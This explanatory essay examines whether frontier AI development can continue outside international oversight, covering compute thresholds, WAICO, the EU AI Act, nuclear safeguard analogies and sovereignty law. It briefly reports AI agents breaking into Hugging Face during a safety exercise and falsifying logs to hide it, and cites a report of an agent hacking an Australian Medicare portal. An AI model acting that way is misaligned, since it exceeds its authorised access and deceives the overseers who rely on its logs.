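# Can frontier AI development continue outside internationally recognised oversight, and what would recognition require?

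## Who develops frontier AI, and which international bodies oversee it

Frontier AI development is the training and improvement of general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies do nearly all of it, most of them American and the rest mainly Chinese. International oversight would mean that a body acting for more than one state sets rules on AI development, with some means of checking compliance. Such oversight has existed for decades in nuclear energy, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. AI has no equivalent, and as of December 2026 no international body can license, halt or inspect the training of a frontier model.

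Since 2024, governments have created several international arrangements for AI, including a treaty on human rights, a UN panel of scientists, a new organisation in Shanghai and a channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting accidents. Some political leaders want to go much further. If they succeeded, could a state, company or other actor continue developing frontier AI without joining, and what would an outsider have to show before the others accepted it? Both answers depend on who the developers are, what they need, and how little the present arrangements require of them.

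### Frontier models and the compute behind them

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes frontier models as the most advanced AI ever created, able to reason through complex problems, write software and power "agents", which are programs that use digital tools on their own. This definition is relative, since a model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in two years. Rules for frontier models therefore need a separate test, usually the amount of compute used in training.

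To train a model, a developer starts with a neural network, which is in essence a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer runs text and other data through the network and changes the parameters a little at a time so that its predictions improve. Every change takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, and the unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For the main phase of training there is a simple rule of thumb:

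training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

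Compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Better data and methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and developers now use much of their compute in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. A threshold in FLOP will catch large training runs but may miss small, efficient ones. Such thresholds appeal to regulators because compute requires hardware, which has a physical location.

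An ordinary computer processor works through a few streams of instructions at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands of multiplications in parallel, with very fast memory alongside to supply the data. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If delays in moving data between chips reduce that speed to 40 per cent, a single H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 10,000 of them would need about 29 days. Frontier training therefore happens in large data centres, and the supply of chips comes up in almost every proposal for controlling it.

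Since developers own many different chips, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, where a chip with twice the throughput of an H100 counts as two. The measure is a bit crude because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one because it does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its larger, faster memory lets it run large models noticeably better. The difference has some political weight because the United States has let Chinese buyers have some chips under licence, including the H200, while restricting their access to the most advanced hardware, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster.

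### The firms and states at the frontier

The American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Nvidia also trains models, but matters mostly because it supplies chips to the other developers. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and several of them publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* puts the number of Chinese AI enterprises at more than 6,200. Very few of them train models near the frontier. Firms elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, build capable models with much less compute.

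Observers disagree about how far apart the two countries are. According to VOA's report on the two governments' talks, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He says this complicates any cooperation. A few other places hold parts of the supply chain but do not develop frontier AI. The main ones are Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print them.

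Frontier AI has so few developers, in so few countries, that an oversight regime would cover almost all of it if the United States and China both joined and almost none of it if neither did, however many other states signed.

### What the existing arrangements can do

Several international arrangements deal with AI. The table lists each one's membership, legal force and inspection powers, and the position of those who stay out.

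| Arrangement | Who belongs | Does it bind? | Can it inspect developers? | What happens to those outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | No | No | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN member states | No | No | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify, including some outside Europe | Yes, for parties | No; each party supervises its own territory | Nothing |
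| EU AI Act | 27 EU states | Yes, for any provider that puts a model on the EU market | Yes; the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Nothing, unless they want to sell in the EU |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | As a founding treaty; no limits on AI development announced | No such power announced | Nothing announced |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | No | No | No access to the channel |
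| APEC leaders' text, November 2026 | 21 economies | No | No | Nothing |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel writes a yearly assessment of the evidence. Its terms of reference require the assessment to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

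The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, shows the limits of such a mandate. Reuters, in a report carried by VOA, said nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The panel responded by warning of an "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. The warning may have carried some weight with governments, but the panel had no power to make OpenAI hand over the logs or to stop it from repeating the exercise.

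The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty open to states outside the Council, a human rights organisation of 46 European countries that is separate from the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature, but signing does not oblige them to carry it out unless they also ratify it. China took no part in the drafting.

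The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Article 3 leaves most frontier training outside its scope. The article excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It also excludes national defence and lets each party decide how to deal with private companies that are not acting for the state. Parties report to a conference of the parties, and there is no inspectorate. A state could therefore ratify the convention, comply with it fully, and still let a company on its territory train a model of any size.

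The EU AI Act provides much stronger enforcement powers. It is a regional law, but it applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, order its withdrawal from the market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act meets the definition of international oversight at the head of this section because it sets binding rules, with checks by a body acting for 27 states.

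The EU AI Act applies only when a model is offered in Europe, so a company that trains a frontier model in Texas or Hangzhou and never offers it in Europe has no obligations to the European Commission. This is a serious limit when developers can get a lot of value from a model without releasing it, for instance by having it write their own code. The Act also does not cover military uses. The EU has shown that a large market can set conditions for entry, but it does not govern the training of frontier models worldwide.

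The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest body. Foreign ministers and other representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, whose purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

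Ratification has only begun. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members. His remarks, in 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), make clear that the organisation was still being set up. Russia has accepted the agreement by government decree. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, says that both the agreement and the decree entered into force on 26 November, so it is unclear whether the treaty itself took effect that day or only Russia's acceptance of it.

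The Chinese state broadcaster's summary of WAICO's plans, preserved in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), lists three lines of work: helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching countries that have technology with countries that want it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. It also calls the organisation a platform for exchange and, most importantly for oversight, includes a promise that membership will not put unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Members accept an organisation, perhaps a budget, and a forum for discussion, but nothing Chinese officials have announced would oblige them to limit, declare or open up a training run.

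Membership is also a poor guide to who accepts oversight. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists the original 29, which include only one frontier power, China, and no EU members. Kenya and Kazakhstan are also on the list, but joining one camp's organisation evidently did not stop them from asking for a stronger body, since their leaders were among those who in September called for a UN body able to verify compliance.

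The United States and China have no common organisation for AI, but they have agreed to talk about it. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, the White House announced in a fact sheet a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Tribune. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", which the Trump administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence", so the term does not limit the talks to systems smarter than people.

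The channel lacks much of what it needs to work. Paul Triolo, a China analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might meet Triolo's threshold if the target had been Chinese, but might well not meet Chan's. Under either threshold, the governments would use the channel to report accidents after they happened, and neither could use it to monitor or influence the other's training runs.

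Leaders met again in November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Their declaration (APEC, 2026) said very little about regulating AI, though observers had expected China, as host, to push for it. According to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), the only mention among its 23 points is praise for efforts to "advance discussions", such as APEC's own AI initiative. APEC could not have imposed binding rules. АиФ's *Участники АТЭС планируют превратить эту площадку в «фабрику идей»* noted that the declaration affirms that the forum works by consensus and on a voluntary, non-binding basis.

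Trump and Xi reached one understanding in China, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television, but VOA reported that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Its exact terms are therefore unknown, and no one could hold either side to them.

### The White House accord and American opposition to global rules

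The arrangement that covers the most frontier developers is national and voluntary. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

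The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and after release, and ensures they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures the company fixes the problems reported.

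The US accord comes closer to frontier training than most international arrangements do, because its monitoring begins before release, but it is weak as oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. A company that falls short faces no penalty under the accord, and no other state takes part. The signatories have not ruled out binding national rules, since the text allows that turning these steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops.

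The American government has consistently opposed binding global rules on AI through 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, led the US delegation to the AI Impact Summit in India in February. The White House summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty" as one of his themes. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also called it something that "we have to watch", according to VOA. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, but that is not currently the position of the government, which would have to sign any treaty.

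### Development outside oversight as the normal case, and three kinds of outsider

OpenAI or DeepSeek could now begin a training run ten times larger than any before it without breaking an international rule. Neither would need permission from an international body or have to notify one. National law applies to both companies, and EU law would also apply if they sold the resulting model in Europe. Frontier development can therefore continue without binding international oversight, as it normally does today.

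We can learn very little from that answer about what would happen under a serious regime, meaning one with binding limits on development, a way to check compliance, and consequences for those who refuse. Today's developers lose nothing by being outside international oversight, because no existing regime offers anything they need. A regime that controlled access to chips or large markets would change the incentives completely for some actors and hardly at all for others. An outsider here is any state, firm or other actor that develops frontier AI without being subject to the oversight in question, and it helps to separate three kinds.

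The hardest case for other countries is a leading power that declines to join. The United States is such a power under its present policy, and China could become one if it saw the rules as a way to freeze an American lead. Each has its own laboratories, money and armed forces, and can veto any UN Security Council measures against it. Either could almost certainly continue developing frontier AI outside the regime, though China would find this harder because its developers still want foreign chips. It is less clear whether a regime would be worth having without one of them.

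A state that depends on imported chips has the same legal right as any other to refuse a treaty, but is far less able to act on that refusal. India is an example, though its firms are not at the frontier. It has stayed out of WAICO, did not sign the leaders' call for a UN body and is not part of the US–China channel, but it belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, as The Tribune notes. Such a government can keep its diplomatic options open for years, but it cannot build a frontier data centre if its suppliers decide not to ship chips.

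A firm or network without a state of its own cannot invoke sovereignty or join a treaty in its own right. It might be a company that moves its operations to whichever country has the loosest rules, or a group of people pooling rented chips across several countries. Its servers are on some state's territory and subject to that state's law, so oversight depends heavily on whether the host state is willing and able to act. Such an actor would have far fewer resources than a state, but it might be harder to find. If a host government chose to shelter it, other states would have to deal with that government as well as the firm or network.

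## What recognition means

International lawyers use "recognition" for several separate acts: treating an entity as a state, granting it a special status under a treaty, and honouring the certificates it issues. The law sometimes forbids recognition of a situation that arises from a grave breach. Treaty status and certificates are likely to matter most for AI.

### States and governments

The *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), an inter-American treaty, is the usual starting point. Its first article requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only 17 countries are parties, but lawyers elsewhere use the same list, and the American Society of International Law's entry on the convention calls it the generally accepted standard.

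There are two main theories of what recognition adds to these facts. On the declaratory theory, an entity that meets the criteria is already a state, and other governments only acknowledge it. Article 3 of the convention follows this theory by making a state's political existence independent of recognition. On the constitutive theory, recognition creates the state as a legal person. Oddly, the same territory could then be a state for France but not for Brazil, and would owe nothing under international law to any government that refused to recognise it. Cases like Rhodesia, whose white-minority government declared independence in 1965, are hard to explain on the declaratory theory. Rhodesia had a territory, a population and a working administration, yet no state recognised it. Vijai Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, finds problems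 in both theories and thinks the criteria themselves are too rigid for present practice.

Recognising a government is a separate decision from recognising a state, because a state survives a change of rulers. Afghanistan remained a state when the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, but no country recognised the Taliban as the Afghan government until Russia did in July 2025.

None of this offers much to a private AI developer. In 1967 a British family declared a disused anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea independent and named it Sealand. In 2000 a company called HavenCo began hosting data there, supposedly beyond the reach of national law. No state has ever recognised Sealand, a German court held in 1978 that it was not a state, and HavenCo closed in 2008. A frontier developer that tried the same thing would also need hundreds of megawatts of power and a supplier willing to ship it chips. The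 leading powers have no use for this kind of recognition either, because the United States and China are already accepted as states.

### Status under a treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its parties into two classes. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and agrees not to build nuclear weapons.

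Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a non-nuclear-weapon state must place all its nuclear material under safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities and materials to place under safeguards. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements and five had voluntary ones. The remaining three, India, Israel and Pakistan, are outside the NPT and have agreements that cover only particular facilities and materials.

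An AI treaty could work similarly. It might define a "frontier AI state" as one whose developers had trained a model above some amount of compute before a given date, and let those states continue under light inspection while everyone else accepted a cap. This form of recognition would probably interest a leading power most, because it could join without giving up its lead.

The choice of cut-off date would matter a great deal. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after its cut-off, so no state could qualify by rushing to test a weapon. A future date for AI would invite a rush of very large training runs before it. A past date would avoid that but would permanently shut out late arrivals, which has been India's complaint about the NPT for decades. Proving who qualified would also be harder than under the NPT, because other countries can detect a nuclear test from far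 away, while a past training run leaves only records that the developer controls.

### Certificates

Civil aviation depends on a more modest kind of recognition. Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires each party to accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences of the state where an aircraft is registered. This applies only if the requirements behind them are "equal or above the minimum standards" set under the convention, as quoted in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO, a UN agency, sets those standards and audits national regulators against them. When a Brazilian airliner lands in Paris, the French authorities therefore rely on Brazil's certificate instead of certifying the aircraft again.

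Another ICAO paper describes the result as a safety system based on "mutual trust and recognition", but countries can withdraw that trust. In March 2019, after two crashes, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the American regulator that had certified it. Recognition of a state, by contrast, is "unconditional and irrevocable" under Article 6 of the Montevideo Convention. No government would sensibly give a foreign AI developer recognition that it could not attach conditions to or withdraw.

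*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the aviation model to frontier AI. An international organisation would certify that a state's laws and regulators meet a common standard, and the state's own regulator would oversee the companies. Members could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions. This is the most useful form of recognition for a state that depends on imported chips, because it gives access to chips and export markets without requiring great-power status. A company could also benefit by moving to a certified country.

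A system in which governments honour each other's certificates for AI models would be harder to run than the aviation system. An aircraft design changes slowly and has decades of accident data behind it, whereas a developer may alter a model several times a year, and experts have not agreed on a minimum safety standard for models. A government would have to place a lot of trust in the foreign regulator that issued a certificate.

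### The duty not to recognise

In some cases states have a legal duty to withhold recognition. Under Article 41 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, completed by the UN's International Law Commission, when a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm, other states must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. A peremptory norm is a rule that states cannot set aside even by treaty, such as the prohibitions of aggression, genocide and slavery. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often cite them as evidence of customary law.

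The best-known application, to Namibia, is older than the articles. South Africa governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate and stayed after the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. In a 1971 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found South Africa's presence illegal and told UN members to avoid any dealings that implied it was legal. The court made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would have harmed the people of Namibia.

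Frontier AI development does not come close to this threshold. Training a model breaches no peremptory norm, and a state that never joined an AI treaty would not be in breach of it. A member that broke the treaty would normally commit only an ordinary breach. The duty could still affect AI indirectly. For example, if an occupying power licensed a data centre on annexed land, other states would have to treat the licence as invalid because of the annexation. A peremptory norm against some kind of AI would need acceptance by the international community of states as a whole, and governments have not yet agreed even on voluntary limits. Refusing to recognise an outsider's AI programme would therefore be a policy choice that any government could reverse.

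### Membership, compliance and recognition

A state becomes a member by consenting to a treaty or joining an organisation. It complies if its conduct matches the rules, whether or not it has accepted them. Recognition depends on what other states accept. The nuclear record has many cases in which membership, compliance and recognition did not go together.

| Case | Party to the NPT? | Does it keep to safeguards? | Do others accept its nuclear status? |
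|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco, 2024 | Yes | Yes; the IAEA concluded that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use | Yes |
| Iran, June 2025 | Yes | No; the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations | In part; the United States denied its claimed right to enrich uranium |
| China, 1989–1992 | No | Voluntarily, at sites it chose to offer | Yes, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| India, since 2008 | No | Yes, at the civilian sites its agreements cover | In part; suppliers trade with it, but the NPT gives it no special status |

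China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in September 1989, according to the agency's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), two and a half years before China joined the NPT. France's agreement took effect in 1981, eleven years before it joined. Both could wait to join because the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state already covered them. Iran had been a member for decades, but the United States still did not accept its enrichment programme.

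### Taiwan

Taiwan fits none of these rows. Its government, formally the Republic of China, lost China's seat at the UN in October 1971 and then its place in the IAEA. About a dozen states recognise it today. It ratified the NPT in 1970, but most countries no longer regard it as a government that can be a party. According to a White House message to Congress on nuclear cooperation with Taiwan, its political status prevents it from formally joining such treaties, but it keeps the commitments voluntarily. International inspectors still visit its nuclear sites.

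They do so mainly under an agreement that the IAEA, Taipei and Washington signed on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN vote. IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out the mechanism. The United States had been supplying Taiwan with equipment and material under a 1955 agreement that limited them to peaceful use and gave Washington the right to check. Under the 1971 agreement, the IAEA does the checking instead. It keeps an inventory of what the United States supplied, the facilities that use it, and any plutonium or similar material that Taiwan produces with it. While an item is on the inventory, the United States suspends its own inspection rights over it. If the agency's board decides that it can no longer vouch for the item, the item comes off the inventory and the American rights resume.

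The 1971 agreement lasts as long as the American cooperation agreement, which it defines to include any replacement for the 1955 text. That definition mattered after Washington ended diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979. The current replacement is between two nominally unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. It entered into force on 22 June 2014, according to *Taiwan-U.S* (2025), a page from Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission.

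The arrangement appears to be fully in operation. The IAEA's 2023 list names the 1971 agreement as one of two that the agency applies in Taiwan. The other, reproduced in IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), covers a research reactor. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with agreements in force and adds "Taiwan, China" in a footnote. IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) says the agency's relations with the authorities there are "non-governmental" by decision of its board.

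The Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* (2025) describes routine and unannounced inspections, and says that Taiwan accepted the IAEA's stricter additional measures in 1998 through an exchange of letters. The page dates the three-way agreement to 1964, but that agreement is from 1971 and replaced an earlier one from 1964.

Taiwan therefore complies without being a member, and whether it is recognised depends on the purpose. Most governments refuse to treat it as a state but are willing to rely on the IAEA's findings about its nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* notes that the World Trade Organization, the Asian Development Bank and APEC all admit it as an economy or a customs territory. Calling an actor "recognised" means very little unless we specify who accepts it and as what.

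The precedent's dependence on the United States is a serious weakness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group, records in its profile *Taiwan* that Taiwan once pursued nuclear weapons and gave up the effort. The research reactor at the centre of that effort was under IAEA safeguards, and it took American pressure to close it in 1988. Washington had leverage because it was the supplier. American law generally requires a cooperation agreement before any significant nuclear export (Department of Energy, *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*) and provides for halting exports to a country that tests a nuclear device or violates safeguards (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Any of the three parties can end the 1971 agreement on six months' notice, although safeguards would continue on material already produced.

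An AI body could apply the same arrangement to chips. The exporting country would sell them on condition that an international inspector kept an inventory of them, and would regain its own right to inspect them if the international inspector failed to do its job. The buyer would not have to be a member of the body, or even a state that the members recognised. Taiwan would take part as a supplier, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

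### How many states must accept a body

International oversight consists of shared rules with checks on compliance. It is internationally recognised when states accept its findings about a developer or a national regulator as valid and treat them as grounds for granting rights, such as permission to buy chips, access to a market, or exemption from sanctions. The EU AI Act meets this definition among the EU's 27 members, since a provider that complies can sell in all of them. No government outside the EU grants a developer any rights based on the European Commission's findings. WAICO has announced no power to make findings, so its members have no findings to recognise.

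The definition does not say how many states must accept the findings, but a simple count would be a poor test. More than 150 UN members recognise Palestine, and the IAEA has had a safeguards agreement in force with it since 2022, but Palestine is not a full UN member because the United States vetoed its admission in 2024. Similarly, a body with 150 members could certify a developer and be unable to get it advanced chips.

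Negotiators of nuclear treaties named the states whose participation they considered essential. The NPT needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states before it entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, so the treaty is not in force despite more than 170 ratifications overall. Each named state can block a treaty, which is a good reason to keep the list short. Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI regime might have to begin with a small group and expand.

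For frontier AI, which governments' acceptance is essential depends on who the outsider is. A state that imports its chips needs acceptance from the governments that control the supply, chiefly the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and their acceptance would matter more to it than that of a hundred others. A company also needs acceptance from the country that hosts its data centres and from the countries where it hopes to sell. If the outsider is the United States or China, acceptance by the other matters most, because no group of smaller states could offer either of them much in return for submitting to inspection. A worldwide regime would therefore need at least those two and the main chip suppliers. Taiwan could not ratify the treaty in the ordinary way, and China would probably object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan's participation would require a separate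 arrangement like the one of 1971.

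## Sovereignty: the legal case for staying outside, and its limits

A government that wants to train frontier models outside an international regime has a simple legal argument available:

1. A state may do anything that no rule of international law forbids.
2. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it.
3. No rule of customary law forbids the training of frontier models. (Customary law is unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding.)
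4. A state that declines to join an AI treaty may therefore lawfully go on training them.

The conclusion is correct as the law stands in December 2026, but a state that is free to train a model may still be legally responsible for harm the model causes in other countries. Companies cannot use the argument.

### The freedom to do what no rule forbids

The usual authority for this freedom is the Lotus case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ). In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship in international waters, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected that no rule gave Turkey jurisdiction over him. The court ruled that Turkey did not need such a rule. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore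 be presumed", it held, so France had to find a rule prohibiting the trial, and could not.

Lawyers have long disputed the Lotus judgment. The judges split six to six, the president's casting vote decided the case, and states later used a treaty to change its rule on ship collisions. When the ICJ reasoned in a similar way about Kosovo's declaration of independence in 2010, Judge Bruno Simma objected that the absence of a prohibition does not show that the law permits an act. His objection does little to weaken the case for staying outside, because an outsider only needs its training not to be prohibited.

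A government could also cite a better precedent, the ICJ's 1986 ruling in Nicaragua v. United States, which found that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule. It would be odd if international law left states free to build up weapons but restricted their training of general-purpose software. International law does, however, restrict how states use weapons. In 1996 the ICJ found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such, but said that using them would generally violate the laws of war. Similarly, a state that can lawfully train a model cannot lawfully use it for an attack that would be illegal by other means.

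Other states have the same freedom. No general rule obliges them to sell chips to an outsider, though trade agreements may limit what they can refuse.

### Treaties and consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, a treaty can bind such a state only if the parties intend it to and the state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. The United States never ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law, and the principle predates the convention. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that France could not use the Treaty of Versailles to abolish the customs-free zones around Geneva, because Switzerland was not a party to the treaty and had not agreed to abolish them.

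Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on training compute signed by China and every NATO member, with some weaker but still capable AI states left outside. Those states would have no duty to observe the cap, but Finke expects the signatories to press them to join. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a treaty banning superintelligence and suggests in the magazine Persuasion that the treaty's members could deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. States may normally refuse to export to a country that has done nothing wrong, so the members would not need to prove a breach first.

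A state can take on obligations without joining a treaty. A country that imports its chips might accept a compute limit in writing as a condition of supply, and Article 35 would then bind it to that limit if the treaty's members had intended this. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification must also not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not ratify, which is why the United States wrote to the UN in 2002 to disown its signature of the International Criminal Court's statute. A government that wants full freedom should therefore not sign, since withdrawing from a treaty it has joined is more complicated.

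### Custom and persistent objection

Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves open the possibility that a treaty's rules will also bind non-parties by becoming customary law. This is the most serious long-term objection to the outsider's argument. If a hundred states adopted a compute cap, enforced it against their own companies for fifteen years, and protested whenever anyone exceeded it because they considered that illegal, a court might find that the cap had become a general rule. It might take less than fifteen years. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, states let satellites pass overhead without protest, and within a decade they had accepted free passage through outer space as law.

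Customary international law requires general state practice and a belief that the law demands it. The ICJ applied this test strictly in 1969, when Denmark and the Netherlands claimed that a treaty rule on dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. The court rejected the claim, requiring practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China, and both allow the training that a customary rule on AI would forbid.

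About 190 other states train no frontier models, but this does not support the case for a ban, because most of them lack the money or the chips. In the Lotus case, France pointed out that states had rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions at sea. The court answered that abstention counts as evidence of customary law only when states abstain because they feel a duty to.

Political declarations are also weak evidence. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Australia and 21 other countries called for global oversight of AI development on 21 September 2026. The United States and China have not endorsed that call, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. In 1996 the ICJ considered a much longer series of General Assembly resolutions against nuclear weapons and still found no customary ban,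 partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained.

Even if a customary rule emerged, a state that had opposed it throughout could claim an exemption as a persistent objector. In 1951 the ICJ said that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays could not apply to Norway, which had always resisted it. The objection must be clear, public and maintained while the rule is forming. The Trump administration's rejection of "global governance" of AI is public enough, but it is aimed at institutions in general, and a later president could abandon it. China has been less explicit, and if it kept quiet while others turned a cap into law, it might find it hard to object afterwards.

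India or any other chip importer could easily protect its position by objecting early. The exemption's one firm limit is that it does not apply to peremptory norms, and no such norm on AI is emerging.

### What the Security Council could impose

The UN Security Council can bind states that have refused a treaty. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it may order measures once it finds a threat to the peace, and every UN member has agreed in Article 25 to carry out its decisions. This is technically consistent with the principle of consent, since states consented to the arrangement when they joined the UN.

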